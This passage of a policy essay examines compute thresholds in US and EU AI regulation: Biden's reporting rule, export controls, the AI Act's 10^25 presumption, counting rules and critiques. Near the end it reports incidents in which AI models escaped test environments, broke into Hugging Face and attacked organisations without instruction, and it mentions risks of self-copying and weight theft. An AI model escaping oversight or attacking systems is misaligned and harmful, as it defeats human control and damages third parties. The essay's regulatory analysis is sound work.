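| A cluster in one data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing it | Its existence, location and total computing power |
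| A foreign customer's training run of more than 10^26 operations on such a cluster | The American cloud company | The customer's identity and the existence of the run |

The reporting threshold for clusters, groups of chips linked closely enough to work on one job, was 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100 chips and could reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations within a month. Commerce would therefore have learned which companies could cross the model threshold that quickly, even if they had declared no plan to do so. The thresholds counted whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic, so a developer could not avoid them by changing the format of its numbers.

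For foreign developers, Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. Under it, he told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with malicious hacking. The default test for such a model was 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size in the table. Zach Harned, a lawyer at the firm Fenwick, explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that researchers were learning to spread one training run over several data centres, so a customer who did this might never use a cluster that met the definition.

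All these numbers were provisional. Commerce was to write its own "technical conditions" for models and clusters after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. It could do so without Congress or a new order, and the text would have allowed it to use a test of abilities instead of a count of operations. This flexibility addressed the worry that a fixed number would become outdated. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, later extrapolated the growth of AI computing to forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Officials who wanted to keep watching only a few developers would have had to raise the threshold several times.

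### A defence law as the legal basis

Biden could order all this without a new law because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of how well industry could support the country's defence. The Act is meant to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence requires, and it defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security. An earlier order had delegated the power to collect this information to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security also runs export controls. The Bureau already surveyed important industries under the Act, so it had an office and a form of questionnaire that it could adapt to AI.

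The Bureau had to justify its questions as a study of the defence industry. When it proposed permanent rules in September 2024, it explained at length in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and satellites used AI, and that the country would need the best models to stay competitive. It argued that the government should therefore know how many companies were building such models, so that it could decide whether to "stimulate development". The Bureau added that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military use and that enemies might disable or manipulate them. It mentioned only after this that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons.

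The Bureau gave more prominence in its press material to its hope of limiting misuse. But the legal argument shows that a rule's public purpose can be only loosely connected to its legal basis. Biden's order justified collecting the information by citing models' dangerous abilities, while the Bureau could have used the same information to encourage companies to build dangerous models faster.

The Act's power to gather information was useful but seriously limited for anyone hoping to prepare for AGI-scale systems. Officials could inspect premises, which went well beyond the questionnaires the Bureau actually used, and an official worried about loss of control could have asked for much the same facts as one worried about spies. But they could not use this power to stop a training run. If a company had truthfully reported that its new model deceived its testers, section 4.2 would only have let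 officials ask more questions.

### Three dangers in one definition

Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

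The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, nuclear and similar weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight". The first two describe misuse, and the third is most naturally read as loss of control. Its wording is vaguer than that of Anderljung and colleagues, who had written of models "evading" control, because "permitting" could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. But the order also requested tests of self-copying, which a model could do without any malicious user, and this supports the more natural reading.

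A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people exploiting its dangerous abilities. This clause suits concerns about both misuse and harmful behavior that no user requested. A thief could remove a chatbot's refusals to discuss nerve gas, and those refusals would in any case be little evidence of how the model behaved when nobody had asked it for anything harmful.

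The order therefore openly addressed the danger of losing control of AI, and the four subjects for interim testing were split about evenly between what criminals might do with a model and what a model might do itself. But the practical work Biden assigned focused much more on misuse. Section 4.4, on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study the danger and recommend ways to regulate models. It also told the Defense Department to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study biological risks. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. No comparable study covered models that evade control.

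The definition also fit awkwardly with the reporting threshold, because Biden's drafters defined the models by danger but used compute to decide who had to report. This combined the two approaches that had divided Anderljung and colleagues. For the time being, developers had to report any model above 10^26 operations, and Commerce did not need to show that the model was dangerous.

### What a threshold against biological misuse looks like

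The threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models came from a much more specific fear, that someone could use such a model to design a more harmful virus or toxin. Biological sequences are the orders of the chemical units in DNA, RNA and proteins, and a model trained on enough of them learns which sequences tend to work. These models need far less compute than a general chatbot, so the drafters set their threshold at a thousandth of the general one. At the rate implied by Clark's estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations, 10^23 operations would cost about $100,000, which a university department could afford. The biological threshold therefore lacked one of the main advantages of the general threshold, which was to leave small developers alone.

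The biological threshold also fitted badly with the rest of section 4.2. The duty to report applied to dual-use foundation models, which had to be trained on broad data and work in a wide range of contexts. A program trained only on proteins would probably not meet that description, however dangerous it was. The threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could add a larger quantity of ordinary text and be subject instead to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. When the Bureau drafted its permanent rule in 2024, it left out biological models and planned to address them in a separate survey.

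The general threshold covered models with abilities that sequence models lack. A model trained on general text can coach a novice through failed experiments, write malicious software or deceive its overseers. Most importantly, drafters who use a general threshold do not need to know in advance which ability will matter, so it was useful against unknown dangers, including those of AGI-scale systems.

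The order's most direct measure against biological weapons was DNA screening, which did not depend on compute. Biden told officials to create a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and later to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that followed it. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got the design from a chatbot, a specialised program or a textbook. A government interested only in preventing such attacks might have put most of its effort into screening.

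### Where 10^26 came from, and what exceeded it

Section 4.2 of the order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* had listed the number as one option in its appendix three months earlier. The order's list of dangers closely resembles that paper's, so the drafters may well have taken the number from it too. But 10^26 is also the first power of ten above the compute used to train the models of the time, and other people could have arrived at it independently.

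The 10^26 threshold was certainly above the models available when Biden signed the order. Kumar and Manning use an estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out after the signing. The Bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI estimates that by April 2025 two publicly available models had passed 10^26 and about 30 had passed the European threshold of 10^25.

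While the order was in force, the model threshold covered few released models and possibly none. This mattered less because companies also had to report what they planned to train. A model released in the spring of 2025 would have been in preparation during 2024, when the duty applied, so officials had a chance to learn about a new generation of models before the public did. But they could not practice on models already in use, which might have helped them learn to read the reports.

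### The survey and the rule that Commerce never finished

The Bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. That protection probably made companies more willing to answer fully, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the government learned about training plans, security or dangerous abilities.

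On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reporting. Anyone in the United States, and any American company's foreign branches, would have to email the Bureau each quarter if they had done any of the covered work or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The company would then have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify further points. After reporting, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

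Suppose a company had decided in December to start a training run on 1 June. It would have had to notify the Bureau by 15 January and answer the first questions by about the middle of February, more than three months before the run began. Erben and colleagues later estimated that developers can be sure how much compute a run will use one to three weeks ahead, so the proposal would have given officials much earlier warning. That warning would have been less accurate, however, because plans made half a year ahead often change.

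The draft also defined how to count training operations. Training included pre-training and the later stages that refine a model. A multiplication followed by an addition, the most common step in training, counted as two operations. The Bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the minimum speed of a cluster's internal connections from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, which closed part of the gap that Harned had described.

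The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, all of them rich technology companies, and that reporting would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, and the labor would cost very little compared with a $100 million training run. The range is surprisingly wide given that the Bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, and the reason may be confidentiality more than ignorance.

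Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the Bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the proposal was still on the Bureau's list of pending and recent rules in September 2025. Trump had revoked the order it was based on eight months earlier, and the listing did not require anyone to report anything.

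### The same number as an export control

In its last week in office, the Biden administration also used 10^26 in export controls. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, controlled where companies could send advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the restriction on weights as the first of its kind. The framework sorted countries into tiers. Most could buy a limited number of chips, or more if they met security standards or made an agreement with Washington. Exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained forbidden.

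The Framework created a new category of controlled goods for models. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, a company would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed-weight model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau provided exceptions and could adjust the threshold. The Framework still went much further than section 4.2 of Biden's order, because it let the government refuse exports rather than just requiring companies above 10^26 to report what they were doing.

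The reason for watching these models had also changed. The Bureau justified the controls by national security and foreign policy. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes the Framework as the end of a four-year effort to hobble China's access to advanced chips while keeping the United States ahead in AI, and Kumar and Manning likewise say it aimed to maintain the lead of America and its allies. The change was not total, since hostile states can misuse models too. But the limitation to closed weights fits the competitive purpose much better, because secret weights are worth protecting if the goal is to stay ahead. Published weights are the easiest to misuse, because nobody can withdraw them or enforce refusals, yet a developer would have needed no licence to publish its model for anyone to download, including in Beijing. American export rules generally exempt published information,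 which partly explains this.

This history is evidence against the hope that talking about misuse would keep governments from racing to build AGI. Within 15 months of Biden's order, officials were using the reporting rule's 10^26 threshold to protect a national lead. A threshold that picks out the most capable models because they are feared can also serve a government that wants to own them. Talk of misuse didn't cause the effort to protect that lead, since the United States had restricted chip sales to China a year before the order, but it did nothing visible to prevent it.

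### Two repeals

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the revoked order as his predecessor's attempt to paralyse the industry. His complaint was about American leadership and the burden on companies, so he did not need to argue that models were safe, that 10^26 was the wrong number or that the danger of biological weapons was exaggerated.

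Quarterly emails from at most 15 companies seem unlikely to have paralysed anything. But section 4.2 was part of a long order that also covered far more divisive subjects, such as discrimination, and Trump revoked the whole order. Congress had never enacted the threshold, so he could remove it with a signature. The preparatory argument for misuse rules depends on the institutions they create surviving until AGI-scale systems arrive, and this one lasted less than 15 months. No one can know whether a reporting rule openly defended by the danger of superintelligence would have lasted longer, but a rule written into statute would have been harder to remove.

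Companies were to start complying with the Framework on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau said the new requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement, and on the same day warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips and letting American chips train Chinese models. The new administration still aimed to keep ahead of China, but it disagreed with the old one about how to treat other countries.

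In May 2026, a year after the press release announcing its repeal, the Framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, although officials were acting as if it had gone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The administration also had difficulty replacing the Framework, and in March 2026 it withdrew a draft of new chip rules. Commerce had promised that the new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who knew the draft told Freifeld that it also looked quite burdensome.

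The Bureau formally rescinded the Framework on 19 November 2026 through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change abolished the category for model weights and with it the 10^26 licensing threshold, which the Bureau had never enforced. The new rule restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It measures the capacity of the chips a data centre supplies, not the number of operations in a training run. Its stated purpose is to keep those companies from using American "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" to train advanced models.

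## 2024 to 2026: the European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union set its compute threshold in a statute, the AI Act, so no leader can cancel it by signing an order, as Trump did with Biden's. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, a power that Biden's reporting rule did not give American officials.

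### A late addition to the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their use. The proposal placed strict rules on software that screened job applicants and almost none on spam filters. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because one model could do both jobs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament asked for duties on the developers of such models, regardless of how customers used them. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 and proposed voluntary codes instead. In December the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most advanced, which they identified mainly by the number of operations used to train them.

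*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, an issue paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises this parallel regime because it may lock in one technological approach and misjudge the level of risk. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. In 2023 it did, since GPT-4 had used about twice the threshold number of operations.

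### How the presumption works

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because testing every model for this would take a long time, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer who disagrees has to prove that the model lacks them.

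Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The developer may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer's duties apply while the Commission considers those arguments, and end only if the Commission accepts them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that test scores, or forecasts of scores, could help show that a model is not among the leaders. Safeguards do not count, and they did not count under Biden's definition either.

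Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the level of ability it covers rises over time even if the number of operations stays the same. In 2023, a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have had little basis for denying that it was among the most advanced, but could now plausibly show that it was far behind them. This moving standard suits a regulator looking for dangers nobody has seen before. It suits misuse less well, because a model that can help a novice make a poison doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. In 2024, the Commission explained the standard by saying that society might adapt to increasingly advanced models.

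The Act defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities, as a significant impact on the Union market that comes from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and that can spread at scale. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a risk of this kind to be classified as a systemic-risk model. The definition covers misuse and loss of control equally, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

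The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the size and quality of the training data, the types of input and output, test results, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The list also includes the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

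*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this route for ESM3, a model that designs proteins and took about 10^24 operations to train. That is a tenth of the European threshold, but ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and its guidelines normally apply that term only to models that generate language, or images or video from text.

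Article 55 sets four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer, although it would have under the American export rule of January 2025. The Act exempts companies that release smaller models openly from some of its documentation requirements, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

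### Misuse and loss of control in the Act and the Code

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce the Act and help courts interpret it. Recital 110 cites both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The misuse risks it lists are lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with finding and exploiting software flaws. It also lists interference with critical infrastructure, which could result from either misuse or control problems. The risk of models copying themselves or training other models is the closest the recital comes to describing an AI system that builds its own successor. Other listed risks include discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Much of the wording matches a code of conduct that the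 G7 governments published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order.

European officials therefore never relied on misuse alone. When the Commission promoted its rules in July 2025, it gave easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model as two examples of safety risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted both examples.

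The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received on 10 July 2025, turned the recital's long list into a shorter one. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with Article 55. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the Code requires developers to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model:

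- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.** This is misuse, and mainly concerns how much a model would help people who lack expertise.
- **Cyber offence.** The Code is concerned chiefly with what attackers could do with the model, although a model could also attack computers without instructions to do so.
- **Harmful manipulation.** This covers large-scale or targeted persuasion, which usually requires someone who wants to persuade.
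- **Loss of control.** This is the only one of the four that does not mainly concern misuse.

These are nearly the same four dangers that Anderljung and colleagues gave as examples in July 2023, including persuasion, which Biden's order left out. Developers who sign the Code must do more about the fourth than under Biden's order, which did not require anyone to test for it. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they are expected to examine what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. They are also expected to use at least the best available methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

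Meta refused to sign the Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that it went far beyond the Act. But Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter, the only one that deals with loss of control, but not the chapters on copyright and transparency. The Code's inclusion of loss of control evidently did not deter most of the leading companies. Some of them already tested for it under their own policies, so signing may have required little extra work.

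### Learning to count to 10^25

The Act did not explain in detail how to measure training compute. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts who studied how to classify models, and the European Commission (2025) later published six of the resulting studies. One was the study by Erben and colleagues on compute. Another, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested combining a model's scores on many tests into one measure of general ability, which officials could use alongside the operation count or instead of it.

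The Commission also consulted the public for a month in spring 2025. It then raised the threshold for treating a model as general-purpose from 10^22 operations to 10^23, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows by comparing the draft with the final version. Officials made the change because the smallest models in their evidence came from academic and non-profit groups and were unlike the commercial models that the Act was meant to cover. They also allowed exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

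For the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines use a broader definition of training than Erben and colleagues had recommended. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, even if it did not directly change the model's parameters.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
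| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic examples, most of which it discards. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, the model would be 20% below the threshold.

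Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, they have two weeks to report it to two significant figures and describe their method. If it is lower, they must keep checking throughout the model's life. The rules allow an error of 30 per cent because early estimates are difficult. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 could therefore end up with 1.17 × 10^25.

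The rule on distillation leaves a larger gap. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and use its outputs to train a small one for sale. The computation used to produce those outputs would count toward the small model's total if the data were private, but the computation used to train the large model would not. The small model could therefore be highly capable and still fall below the threshold, so officials would have to notice it and designate it under Annex XIII.

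Companies often adapt someone else's model, and the Commission did not want to regulate every adaptation. Its guidelines make a company responsible for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a modification would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25, which few companies could afford. Even heavy post-training may stay below the limit. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training, so an outside company doing the same work would not have become responsible for the model.

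The one-third limit also leaves a gap that Anderljung and colleagues noticed in 2023. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. But neither company would normally have to tell the Commission, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original amount. The guidelines describe the one-third limit as indicative, so officials can treat an unusual case differently if they learn of it.

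The Commission has difficulty learning when a model crosses the threshold because the system depends on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the other jurisdictions it examined also rely on self-reported figures. The Commission asks developers how they calculated their compute as well as for the total, so it can check their arithmetic, but it can't easily check how many chips ran or for how long.

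### How many models have crossed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it believes fell short but can't confidently exclude. The newest of these models date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Kumar and Manning's figure of about 30 for April 2025 came from the same source and is consistent with this count.

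The count is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI's researchers often worked backwards from test scores. When they tried this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from the American company Inflection, is on the list because the researchers assumed that it used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, although the company's description implies about 8.4 × 10^24.

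Epoch AI's total also differs from the number of models under European supervision. It includes Chinese and Saudi models that their developers may never have offered in the Union, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025, including any of the 33, have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a pre-trained model as part of the same model, new versions of an old model may share the extension.

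Only the Commission knows which models developers have notified. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not seem to have done so. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and that its staff have held technical discussions with them since 2025.

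Outsiders can check whether developers have published summaries of their training data, a duty that applies to all general-purpose models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a survey by an academic group in Ireland, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The survey could not determine whether this broke the rules, because the two may legally be one model if Sol was built on Luna, and only OpenAI and perhaps the Commission know whether it was.

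### Whether to raise the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, although the Parliament or the member governments could veto the change within a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations and review it periodically, and notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

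The Commission has moved slowly. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update and that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months, but that the Commission had promised nothing. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text current to 27 July 2026.

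Raising the threshold to 10^26 would save the AI Office a lot of work, but it would also make the Act depend more heavily on compute. Several of the most capable models might then fall below the threshold, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. Keeping it at 10^25 means officials spend time on models that are no longer advanced, but they can exempt those models one by one if developers ask. A regulator who fears what the next models might do should prefer to cover too many models rather than too few.

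### Enforcement and the summer's escapes

For the first year the Commission could ask developers to comply but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2026 law simplifying the Act delayed its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 but did not change these powers. They are mainly powers over the market, and the Act does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run.

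The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the change, listed "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that had recently drawn public attention. This was probably a reference to incidents disclosed that July, when OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets, so these were failures of control, although they did the kind of damage that misuse rules are meant to prevent.

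The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation based in the Union. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

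The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, which covers testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.

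The Commission has arguments too. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from development, and the guidelines say that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training. The incidents that developers must report under the guidelines include cyberattacks related to a model and a model's theft of its own weights. If the models in these tests were later versions of models already on sale, the Commission could argue that they were legally the same models and that the exemption no longer applied. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

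The guidelines treat a model that a company uses only internally as being on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model used only for AI research might meet neither condition. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could learn of such a model through the threshold before training began and still have no authority over what the model did inside the company.

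## 2024 to early 2026: does training compute still track capability?

Misuse rules can prepare a government for AGI-scale systems only if they cover those systems when developers build them. Rules based on training compute therefore depend on compute remaining a good indicator of which models are most capable. In 2023, the models trained with the most compute, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were also among the most capable. From autumn 2024, developers learned to improve models greatly with little extra compute. GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor.

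### A critique of the count and a defence

Before most of this happened, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One reason she gave was the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

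These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. They sort models by parameter count, but a developer can spend as many operations on a small model as on a large one by training it on more text. Also, none of the models was the best of its time. The leaderboard shows that larger models are not always better, but the largest training runs could still have been producing the best models.

Hooker's objection to the numbers themselves is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 rather than another figure. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, whereas regulators care about abilities. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others have improved erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. By mid-2024, the biological threshold in Biden's order already looked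 misplaced, because a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier models.

Hooker also wanted governments to say which risks they had in mind, because the answer affects what they should measure. This objection applies to officials who defended thresholds as a protection against misuse, since tests of particular abilities would serve that purpose better. Their best reply is that a count of training compute may also catch unforeseen abilities, but this applies to loss of control as much as to misuse.

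Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* appeared in the autumn of 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10^26 threshold. The article accepts that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argues that a filter only has to be better than the alternatives. With no filter, every developer would have to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, including start-ups whose models could not plausibly help anyone make a weapon. Other filters, such as the number of users or the harm a model has done, work only after release. The article therefore favours Heim and Koessler's scheme, which uses compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to restrict.

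This defence relies on the factual claim that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in the largest runs. As an example, the author suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people expected GPT-5 to need.

### Four ways to get more from an operation

Better training methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues report. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 1.3 years later (log 10 ÷ log 6). At twofold a year, the bottom of the range, the same saving would take about 3.3 years.

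Performance that would have taken 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later at the slow rate, and about 5 × 10^23 at the fast rate. Researchers derive these rates from test scores, so the rates may not hold for every dangerous ability.

If every company used the same improved training methods, the largest run would still tend to produce the best model. Officials could still use compute to identify the leading models and would only have to revise the threshold. Epoch AI made this argument in a 2025 essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind.

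A threshold meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, should fall over time, because ever smaller training runs will produce that ability, but one meant to monitor whichever models are most capable should rise with the largest runs. The Transformer article mentions both lowering and raising the threshold and leaves the choice open. Lowering it fast enough to prevent misuse may be impossible. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, any ability that appears in the best models is likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

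Companies also keep their best methods secret, and an AI system might discover new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model with compute below the threshold. The law might not apply to the new model, however capable it was. This possibility is especially important for AGI-scale systems, which by definition could do AI research.

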